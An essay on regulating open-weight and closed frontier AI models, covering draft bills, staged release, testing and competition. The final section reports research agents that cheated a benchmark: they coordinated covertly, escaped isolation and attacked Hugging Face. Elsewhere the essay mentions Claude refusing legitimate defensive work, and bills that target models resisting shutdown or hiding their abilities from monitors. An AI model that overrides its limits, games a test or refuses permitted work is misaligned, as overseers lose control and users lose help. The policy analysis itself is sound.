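Amodei's statement leaves out what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic partly answered this in a draft bill that it circulated to congressional offices in October. According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026), the draft would let the government prohibit a model's release or use only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026)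 says this arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied in a post that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has since promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

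A standard that depends on the word "imminent" could work for hosted models and still place almost no limit on published ones. If Firm A's hosted model turns out to be dangerous, a court can order Firm A to switch it off immediately. The danger from Firm B's model may become imminent only after somebody has downloaded the weights and begun to prepare an attack, and by then an order against Firm B is useless.

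OpenAI took a little longer to settle its position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that, shortly before the company signed the industry letter, a spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that OpenAI had not spelled out. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune (2026) took him to be against a ban, though he did not explicitly say so. OpenAI and Google signed the letter that weekend.

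By 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had asked Congress, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), for mandatory safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities and cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He did not want frontier safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name". He pointed out that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, and are not at the frontier.

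Both companies now favour mandatory rules based on capability, but their proposals have differed. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would not let the outside evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If the law required nothing more, Firm B could get a terrible result and publish its model the next day. In Massachusetts, Axios reported, Anthropic backed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Repeat testing is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. If Firm B's model failed a test six months after publication, defenders would learn of the danger, but Firm B could not recall the weights.

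### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that relies on a single test before launch has to predict what millions of strangers will do with a model. Staged release lets the developer see some of this while it can still change its release plans.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that has published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, sets out one version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence, but they run roughly as follows.

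| Access | Who gets it | What it should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted use | Selected defenders | Time to find weaknesses and patch systems |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Tools that detect and block attacks |
| Study of the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Knowledge of how safeguards fail and how capable an altered model can be |
| Monitored hosted use | The public | Evidence of how people try to misuse the model |
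| Published weights | Anyone | Independent use, after the earlier evidence supports it |

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early hosted access so that they could prepare before the public got the model.

Thinking Machines proposes that the developer choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. It admits that it has not yet worked out which results justify wider access, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. A legislature could not enact the plan until somebody answered these questions. Thinking Machines offers hosted fine-tuning through a platform called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends.

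Thinking Machines' account of Inkling gives a better idea of what the evidence might look like. The company ran its own tests on weapons knowledge, hacking and other misuse. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

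That seems a fair standard for models behind the frontier, but it would make a poor general law. If every release only has to be no worse than what is already public, one reckless release weakens the standard for every later one. The standard also gives little guidance about a model more capable than any previous open model, which is the case that worries people most. Thinking Machines itself says that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

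Özcan and colleagues would give more of the work to public bodies. They want AI safety institutes, the government organisations that evaluate advanced models, to develop risk thresholds and documented testing methods. They think the most urgent task is to find out what open models can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They suggest presenting the evidence in a safety case, a document that makes precise claims about a system's safety, gives the evidence for each claim and explains why that evidence is enough.

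The test result would determine how the developer may share the model. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under arrangements like those that UK Biobank uses for sensitive health data. Others might experiment with it in a sandbox without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too capable to open safely in any form. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also expects stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

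The researcher downloads look like the weak part of this plan because the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. A leaked frontier model could in principle harm anyone, unlike a leaked health database, which harms the people in it. Thinking Machines' earlier stages seem safer because hosted access avoids that particular problem.

Either plan would require Firm B to act like Firm A for a while, with a hosted service and staff to vet and monitor its users. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this takes continuing investment. Meta could easily afford it, but a university group might not be able to. Mishcon de Reya likewise says that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of Amodei's mandatory tests more easily than a small open-source team. It thinks the right answer is a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers, provided that AI laboratories do not set the threshold alone.

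### When equal duties amount to a ban

Critics suspect that this evenhandedness is insincere. The blogger Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that advocating "what amounts to a ban" on open-weight models is the same as advocating a ban.

A rule that applies equally to open and closed developers can still amount to a ban on open release, depending on what it requires. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to monitor its users, recall a faulty model and shut the model down when the government orders it. A firm that keeps its weights private can comply for as long as it runs the model, but a firm that publishes its weights can no longer comply once others have copies. The second firm could obey the law only by keeping its weights private, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

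A bill in the US Congress comes close to imposing such duties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Lieu's office, 2026). Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

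After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of these powers. Incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities from a monitoring system or escapes its operator's control. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

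The definitions seem to keep this from ending open frontier models, at least at first. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. If Firm B only posts weights for download, it offers no hosted service and probably earns much less than $500 million, so it seems to fall outside the Act.

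In that form the bill would burden Firm A but not Firm B, as the White House's testing framework did in August. This fits the bill's origins, as Ted Lieu argued on 6 August that it should pass within the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

The case is harder if Firm B also sells hosted access to its open model, as most of the leading Chinese open developers do. If it earns $600 million a year this way, it is a covered company and must be able to "shut down such technology". That could mean only the copies on its own servers, which Firm B can shut down. But it could also mean every copy that anyone is running, and then Firm B has been breaking the law since it published the model, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. Nothing in the bill settles which reading is right. The duty to notify users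 of a shutdown order applies only "to the extent practicable", but the duty to be capable of a shutdown has no such limit.

The definitions could also change. Homeland Security would have to update them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors that include "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill does not specify whether open release should make a model more or less likely to be covered. One secretary might exempt open models because their developers cannot comply, but a later secretary might include them for the same reason, which could ban the publication of frontier models without a vote in Congress.

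A careful drafter could avoid this by attaching each duty to whoever is running the model. A shutdown duty makes no sense for Firm B, but it does for a cloud company that hosts Firm B's weights, because that company can shut down its own servers. The drafter could also require a result instead of a method. Both firms could in principle obey a law that limits the expected harm from a model, but only Firm A can obey one that requires an off switch. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves towards a limit on harm with its standard that a frontier model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

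Even a well-drafted test would not satisfy every critic of Anthropic. Masnick (2026), writing about Amodei's statement on the technology site Techdirt, claimed in his headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He defends distillation as learning, not theft, and thinks that restrictions on open models would guarantee that developers build the open ecosystem on non-American tools. Much of this criticism is aimed at parts of Amodei's programme other than testing, but it still has some force. Even a perfectly neutral test would not make the whole programme neutral, because tight controls on distillation could weaken open models that would have passed.

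Supporters of a single test can reasonably reply that it should measure danger, so a harmless open model would pass. If a dangerous open model fails where an equally capable closed one passes, that is because publishing the model made it more dangerous. Similarly, an airport noise limit may be a good one even if it keeps out every supersonic airliner.

Iaso is right that the airliner's owner will experience this as a ban. But unlike under a closed-only rule, the result depends on the particular model, so Firm B can try again with a safer one. Thinking Machines expects some models to become less risky to publish as defences improve, so a model that fails now could pass later. Firm A can also fail the test. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability test easier to justify in law than any rule based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm and not about how a company licenses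 its product.

### Which version of the model to test

A single safety test for open and closed models works only if it measures the danger people will actually face. But Amodei's statement does not specify whether examiners should test a model as shipped or after it has been altered.

Suppose examiners give each model 100 hacking tasks and fail any model that completes more than ten. The two firms' models are identical. As shipped, they refuse almost all the tasks and complete four, but with the refusals trained out, they complete 60. If examiners test the shipped version, both firms pass, and within days anyone can download Firm B's model and train out its refusals. If examiners test the altered version, both firms fail, even though Firm A's customers may be unable to access it.

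Neither result seems right. It makes more sense to test each model in the most dangerous state an outsider could realistically get it into. For Firm A, this means attacking the hosted service with everything available to a customer, including prompts that get round refusals and any fine-tuning Firm A sells. If the examiners can get the model to complete only eight tasks, it passes. They should also check how well Firm A protects its weights, because a thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads Firm B's weights. Firm B's model has to stay under the limit with its refusals removed.

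Thinking Machines accepts this for its own models. It writes that developers of open models cannot count refusals as a durable safeguard, so it tested versions of Inkling that it had trained to comply. To pass the test, an open developer has to make a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Some early evidence suggests this can work. Researchers have removed documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data, and the resulting models did worse on tests of harmful capability while keeping their unrelated skills.

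Thinking Machines calls this an open question, since a model that reasons well might work out what its developer left out. Biology may be the easier case, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings. Hacking looks harder, because attackers and defenders use largely the same skills to find flaws. A test like this might therefore rule out open models that are excellent at programming, which is a large part of what people want them for, while allowing ones that are excellent at chemistry homework.

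Examiners can test the alignment of Firm B's model by checking whether it deceives its users or resists shutdown, but the result applies only to the model Firm B trained, not to versions that other people fine-tune. They learn more from the same test of Firm A's model, because Firm A decides what changes its customers can make.

Someone also has to decide how much effort the test should assume an attacker will make. Training a model to stop refusing requests exposes capabilities it already has, but an attacker with a specialist dataset might add new ones. If examiners must by law assume an attacker with unlimited money and skill, probably no capable open model will ever pass, and the test will in effect allow only closed models. Yet such an attacker could train a model from scratch or try to steal Firm A's, and would gain little from Firm B's release. The attackers who gain most are able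 to alter a frontier model but not to build one, so examiners should probably base the test's budget on them.

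## The case for keeping open release lawful

Under a common safety test, Firm B must show that its model is safe enough to publish. People who want open release to stay lawful would put the burden of proof on the government. Firm B could publish unless officials had solid evidence that its model posed an unacceptable risk and that no milder measure would address that risk.

The essay against precaution in AI Frontiers defends this presumption most fully. It starts from the point that estimates of risk vary in how well founded they are, as well as in how high they are. It argues that governments should not ration a general-purpose technology like AI because of projected harms, just as they do not ration electricity or the web. The essay also lists others who can stop an attack, such as banks that block payments, companies that patch their software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA.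 If a DNA company reliably refuses to make a pathogen's genes, a model that can design the pathogen is less dangerous, and the refusal does not burden honest users of AI.

Open release could be regulated and still remain lawful. The essay proposes that, if necessary, the law require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and record why they decided to publish. Firm B would still decide for itself whether to publish.

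When the essay appeared in August 2025, it could describe the advantage the best models gave bad actors as negligible. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos Preview has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. The presumption in favour of release can still hold, but the government could now more easily produce the evidence needed to overcome it, at least about hacking.

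### The advice of 2024 and what has changed

The US government once reached a similar view. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration gathered 332 public comments, then published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Because the evidence did not settle whether to restrict open weights, the agency advised the government to monitor the risks.

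Under NTIA's plan, officials would collect evidence, through compulsory audits if appropriate, and set thresholds for action. They would also measure how long open models took to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If the evidence showed too much risk, they could restrict access. The agency recognized that this evidence might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

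The open developers that NTIA listed in 2024, such as Meta, Google and Mistral, were American or European. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Some of AI models' cyber capabilities are also now plainly dangerous, and Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this area.

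NTIA's report advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them, and the government has followed the advice on restriction more closely. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that American and British evaluators did test Kimi K3's hacking skills after its release and judged them significantly below those of other frontier models. But the testing framework of August 2026 excluded open models. Anyone who relies on NTIA's report today should also support the monitoring it recommended.

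### The letter of July 2026

Open-model companies came together in response to the threat of possible restrictions on Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but Kimi K3's success in July 2026 revived them. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* reported that a senior official had not ruled out further executive action.

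On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations answered with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its signatories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the closed developers with most to gain from a crackdown.

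Two of the three soon joined. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, reports 32 signatories, including OpenAI. PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, reports 77 by 27 July, including Google. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a count of 235 on 2 August, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft put the total above 270 a day later. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, whose chief executive published his own reply.

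The signatories, who never mention China, argue that open weights let a university or small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They say this forces rival developers, cloud companies and chip makers to compete, and lets customers keep their data and whatever they have built. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they reject prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and because closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

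They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models and want targeted legal remedies for cases where someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. But DoorDash, Spotify and Uber, which are better known as buyers of software than as sellers of AI, also signed. They probably want cheaper models and more suppliers, as one would expect if the argument about competition were true.

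The letter is better evidence of how widely industry opposes a general prohibition than of industry's views on the most dangerous models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions once they are warranted, and OpenAI signed while asking for a national framework. The letter also contains no request for the exemption from safety review that MacCarthy criticises.

### Which benefits need frontier weights

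A closed-only rule would not apply to small and older models, so it threatens only the benefits that depend on publishing frontier weights. Supporters of the rule could cite the letter, whose signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else.

The case for releasing frontier weights openly seems strongest for outside research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, researchers who can inspect the weights of only weaker models may miss it.

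Outside scrutiny also finds faults in open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. Several of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others, depending on who the user was. However, finding a flaw does not fix the copies people already have.

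**Control over data.** Organisations can run an open model on their own hardware, which keeps their data away from the model's developer. NTIA gave health care and finance as industries where this can matter, and AI Frontiers calls a closed developer's privacy promises "parchment guarantees". It is less clear how often work that has to stay in-house needs a frontier model. A clinic summarising patient notes can probably use a much smaller one.

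Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a model on a local device avoids the delay of sending data to the cloud, which matters for an electric car or a rescue drone. This is a good reason to keep open models legal in general, but a weak argument against a closed-only rule for frontier models, because a drone cannot carry the hardware they need.

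Open models tend to be cheap because any company with servers can offer them, and these hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute brief. By contrast, Firm A decides who can sell its model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 performed within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. At that ratio, a company that spends $1 million a year on a closed model could save about $800,000 by switching.

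Part of the saving may not last. If Chinese labs distilled American models and sold the results at a subsidy, as some US officials allege, someone else paid for some of the development. The one-point gap also depends on the measure used, as Kimi K3's weaker hacking results suggest. But competition among hosts does not depend on a model's origin, so it would also lower the price of an American model trained without distilling another lab's model.

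**Defence against attackers.** When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, its staff first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. These refused much of the work because, in Hugging Face's words, "their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The staff then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them understand the attack, as Brookings recounts.

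In this incident, open weights helped a victim during an emergency, when there was little time to apply for special access. A closed developer could avoid a repeat by approving defenders in advance and giving them a version that refuses less. Hugging Face is well known and would surely qualify, but a small hospital or a foreign charity might not have applied before an attack. One incident cannot settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

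**Independence from a supplier.** Customers of a hosted model can lose access through no fault of their own. In June 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, and customers could not keep running it themselves. With an open model, customers can keep the current version, but they still depend on someone to publish the next one. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to some of the country's most advanced models. He wants America and its allies to publish their own models on a dependable schedule.

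How much of this a closed-only rule would destroy depends on its coverage threshold. Suppose the rule barred publication of any model less than a year behind the best closed ones. If open models now trail by four to seven months, users would wait another five to eight months for each advance. That would be a real loss, though perhaps a tolerable one. But if the law set the threshold at a fixed amount of training compute, more and more models would cross it as developers used more compute, and users would never get open versions of those models. AI Frontiers calls this a "regulatory cliff" and notes that open models have already reached it in the EU.

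### Competition and power

A startup that wants to sell a coding assistant can begin with another developer's published weights. Anysphere, which created the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it based one of its products on an open model from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Anysphere did not have to train a frontier model from scratch or ask a competitor for permission.

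Under a closed-only rule, the next such startup would have to rent its frontier model from Firm A, which may sell a coding assistant of its own. Anthropic, for example, sells both Claude and Claude Code. Firm A would set the startup's largest cost and see much of how its product worked, and it could change the terms after the startup had attracted customers. The startup could avoid this by training its own frontier model, but few companies can afford to.

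A licence would raise the cost of entry again. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $30 million would spend two-thirds. An exemption for small firms would help only while their models stayed below the frontier, and the firms most likely to challenge the incumbents are those trying to reach it.

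The licensed firms would also help write the test. Regulators would need people who understood frontier models, and most of them would be current or former employees of the companies still allowed to build them. The test could be unfair to open developers even if everyone acted honestly, because engineers who have only run hosted services may believe that a safe developer must monitor its users and be able to shut its model down, which no open developer can do. AI Frontiers criticizes existing standards for already being based mainly on closed developers' practices.

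There is some evidence that closed developers lobby for restrictions on open models. In PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, a reporter said that American AI executives were asking the White House to restrict access to Chinese models. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about those models and said they only wanted a level playing field. PPC Land indirectly quotes an anonymous Axios source as saying that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies bring the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

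Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban, and the claim about repeated proposals rests on one unnamed person. Nvidia and its allies also lobbied against restrictions, and within weeks the White House had exempted open models from its testing framework. The closed labs therefore don't control policy now. The worry is that a closed-only rule would shrink the lobby for open release, since open frontier developers would have no business left to defend.

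Market figures give a mixed picture of how much competition open models provide. The American Spectator's *American Dominance in AI Starts With Open-Weight Models* reports that Chinese models, led by the open ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, accounted for nearly 30% of usage in a study by OpenRouter in 2025, up from about 1% a year earlier. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around among the many models it offers, so the figure does not measure global AI usage, though the magazine presents it that way. DeepSeek had 4.0% of visits to AI platforms in June 2026, down from 5.3% a year before, while ChatGPT had 52.7%, according to web traffic figures cited by PPC Land.

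Counts of modified models are no more reliable. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* gives Alibaba's Qwen more than 113,000 derivatives and says this exceeds Meta's and Google's combined. AI Frontiers credited Meta's Llama alone with 140,000 and Qwen with 160,000, so the two sources must be counting different things. The figures do support the view that open models matter a great deal to developers who build products, while most people who just want a chatbot use a closed one. A closed-only rule would therefore most hurt the companies that might otherwise compete with the large labs' products.

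The concern about power extends to governments as well as private companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, according to PPC Land. Whichever side was right, much depended on a single company and a single court. If Anthropic had also needed a federal licence to operate, the government would have had another way to press it. If only a handful of firms were licensed, a government that wanted to control what AI would do for its citizens would have few firms to persuade.

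The cost of frontier training will cause some of this concentration anyway, and AI Frontiers admits that open release may last only while companies with other profitable businesses are willing to pay for it. While it lasts, open release lets the public avoid depending on the large firms, as long as the published models stay up to date.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

The September dispute over slowing AI development shows a problem with having a few firms supply a whole market. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,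 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that the companies need not wait for one.

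The plaintiffs may well lose. Competitors who say in public that they share an opinion have not necessarily made an agreement, and the essay itself acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle. But the suit raises a real problem. When the only firms in a market discuss delaying their best products, a sincere safety measure can look much like a cartel from outside. Today, if all four companies held back, customers would have at least a partial remedy, because they could switch to an open model from another developer. A closed-only rule would remove that option at the frontier. People who want a slowdown might consider this an advantage, since an open developer who ignored the pause could undo it.

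The legal uncertainty also discourages cooperation that hardly anyone objects to. Felstead (2025) lists output restrictions, market allocation and information sharing among the antitrust concerns that safety cooperation can raise. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers don't let security researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly because the law is too unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already released to the public. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may be why they didn't include unreleased models.

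### Paying for open models

Keeping open release lawful does not make anyone publish a model, so the Manhattan Institute brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposes a trade. The leading labs want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. In return, the labs would provide open models to the public.

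Participation would be voluntary. A lab that claimed the protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, so that businesses could plan around the next release. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The brief attributes much of the success of Chinese models to the irregularity of American releases. It adds that the leading labs keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation.

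This seems to be one of the better ideas in the debate, because it gives the closed labs a reason to support open release. It also fits well with a limited closed-only rule. In the brief's scenario, the labs cooperate at the frontier while a competitive market grows "underneath" it. A law could therefore keep the newest models closed and still require the labs to publish older ones.

The evaluation is the hard part, because a lab that would rather not publish has little reason to make its open version pass and could keep the antitrust protection while its models kept failing. Congress could end the protection after, say, two failures in a row, but then the evaluator would face heavy pressure to pass a dangerous model. Congress would also have to decide whether the safe harbor covers an agreed slowdown. If it does, the law would permit roughly what the subscribers are suing over, and they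 would get the open models in return.

Hedlin proposes instead that the federal government set criteria for performance and safety and promise to pay American developers for open models that meet them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. This could help open labs that struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away, but Hedlin thinks it would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants some agencies to prefer American open models when they buy AI, which would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. And he suggests that closed labs sell distillation rights, so that American open developers could pay to train on their outputs legally.

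Hedlin's main argument is that if Americans stop publishing frontier models, people elsewhere will build on Chinese ones, whose safeguards American officials would have no part in designing. He also thinks the American and Chinese governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards for open models if both countries had such models. Otherwise, an American proposal would look like a pretext for weakening the Chinese industry. That is plausible, but it assumes that American developers can make safeguards that strangers cannot remove. Hedlin expects them to manage this with better research.

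### Regulating a closed market instead

Someone who thinks open frontier models are too dangerous can accept most of the argument about competition and propose regulating the licensed firms. Governments have long regulated railways, telephones and electricity in this way, where they expected too few suppliers for competition to protect customers.

Guaranteed access for researchers is the remedy closest to existing practice. Labs already let selected outsiders test models before release, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, but the lab chooses the outsiders and can stop inviting those who embarrass it. A law could give that choice to a public body and protect researchers who publish unfavorable findings. The researchers would still work on the lab's servers, under its rules, and might lose access to the model halfway through a study if the lab replaced it.

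*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a way round this. Each frontier lab would have to publish a small counterpart to its large model, and researchers could study the small model's internals. A closed-only rule could easily allow these releases, because the small models would fall below the threshold. The proposal's value depends on how well findings from the small model carry over to the large one. If an ability to deceive evaluators emerges only in the large model, research on the small one might miss it.

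A duty not to discriminate would address the case of a startup that rents its model from a competitor. Firm A would have to offer rival makers of coding assistants the same model its own product team uses, at the same price. American law has long required telephone companies to serve customers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination, but it does not appear to impose a similar duty on AI developers.

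But hosted access is supposed to be safer because the developer discriminates, refusing suspicious requests and closing suspicious accounts. A telephone company rarely has to decide whether a caller is a spy, but Firm A would make such judgements constantly, and some would happen to hurt a competitor. An overcautious safeguard apparently caused Claude to refuse to help Hugging Face. If a rival AI company had received the same refusal, a regulator would have trouble telling whether the motive was caution or sabotage.

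Public computing would let universities and small firms train models without buying thousands of chips. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives American researchers computing time, and the July letter's signatories ask for more such help. But training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a typical research grant provides. Even if a university trained one, a closed-only rule would forbid it to share the weights for others to build on, so it would have to run a secure hosting service or keep the model to itself.

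State regulators have long overseen electricity prices, commonly letting a utility recover its costs plus a reasonable profit. This works fairly well because a kilowatt-hour is the same product every year. A frontier model, however, may be out of date in months, and most of its cost comes from research and training that the company also uses for its next model. Setting the price too high would protect the incumbents' profits, and setting it too low would discourage the safety work that the licence was meant to secure. Competition between several closed firms might do better than either, if the licence did not gradually reduce their number.

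A price rule would not let customers change the model. A hospital in Malawi might get hosted access at a fair price and still find that the model handles Chichewa badly. Local engineers could fine-tune the model themselves if they had the weights. Otherwise, they would have to persuade Firm A to improve the model's Chichewa, or hope that the firm sold the right kind of fine-tuning.

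## The case against letting private firms build frontier AI at all

Regulating a closed market makes sense only if private firms should be building frontier models at all. Some politicians, researchers and lab employees think they should not, at least for now. These critics think the most serious risks arise inside the company, before any customer has used the model, and a closed-only rule still lets firms train more capable models.

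Opponents of letting private firms build frontier AI give three reasons: a model may escape its developer's control, competition may push firms to cut corners, and private owners have no mandate to make decisions that affect everyone. Any one of these reasons could be right even if the others are wrong, and they lead to different remedies.

### Models that got out

The best-documented escape ended in the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing many copies of it on a hacking benchmark that included tasks no OpenAI model had solved. The copies ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and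 attacked outside systems for information that would help them cheat.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

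The harm was modest. The agents took over some of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

An optimist can see the incident as carelessness, which a company can fix. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone, and OpenAI had left off safeguards it uses for its public products. The company later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests. However, an OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks earlier,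 and the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what they meant.

OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, better isolated its test environments and required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. In August it paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

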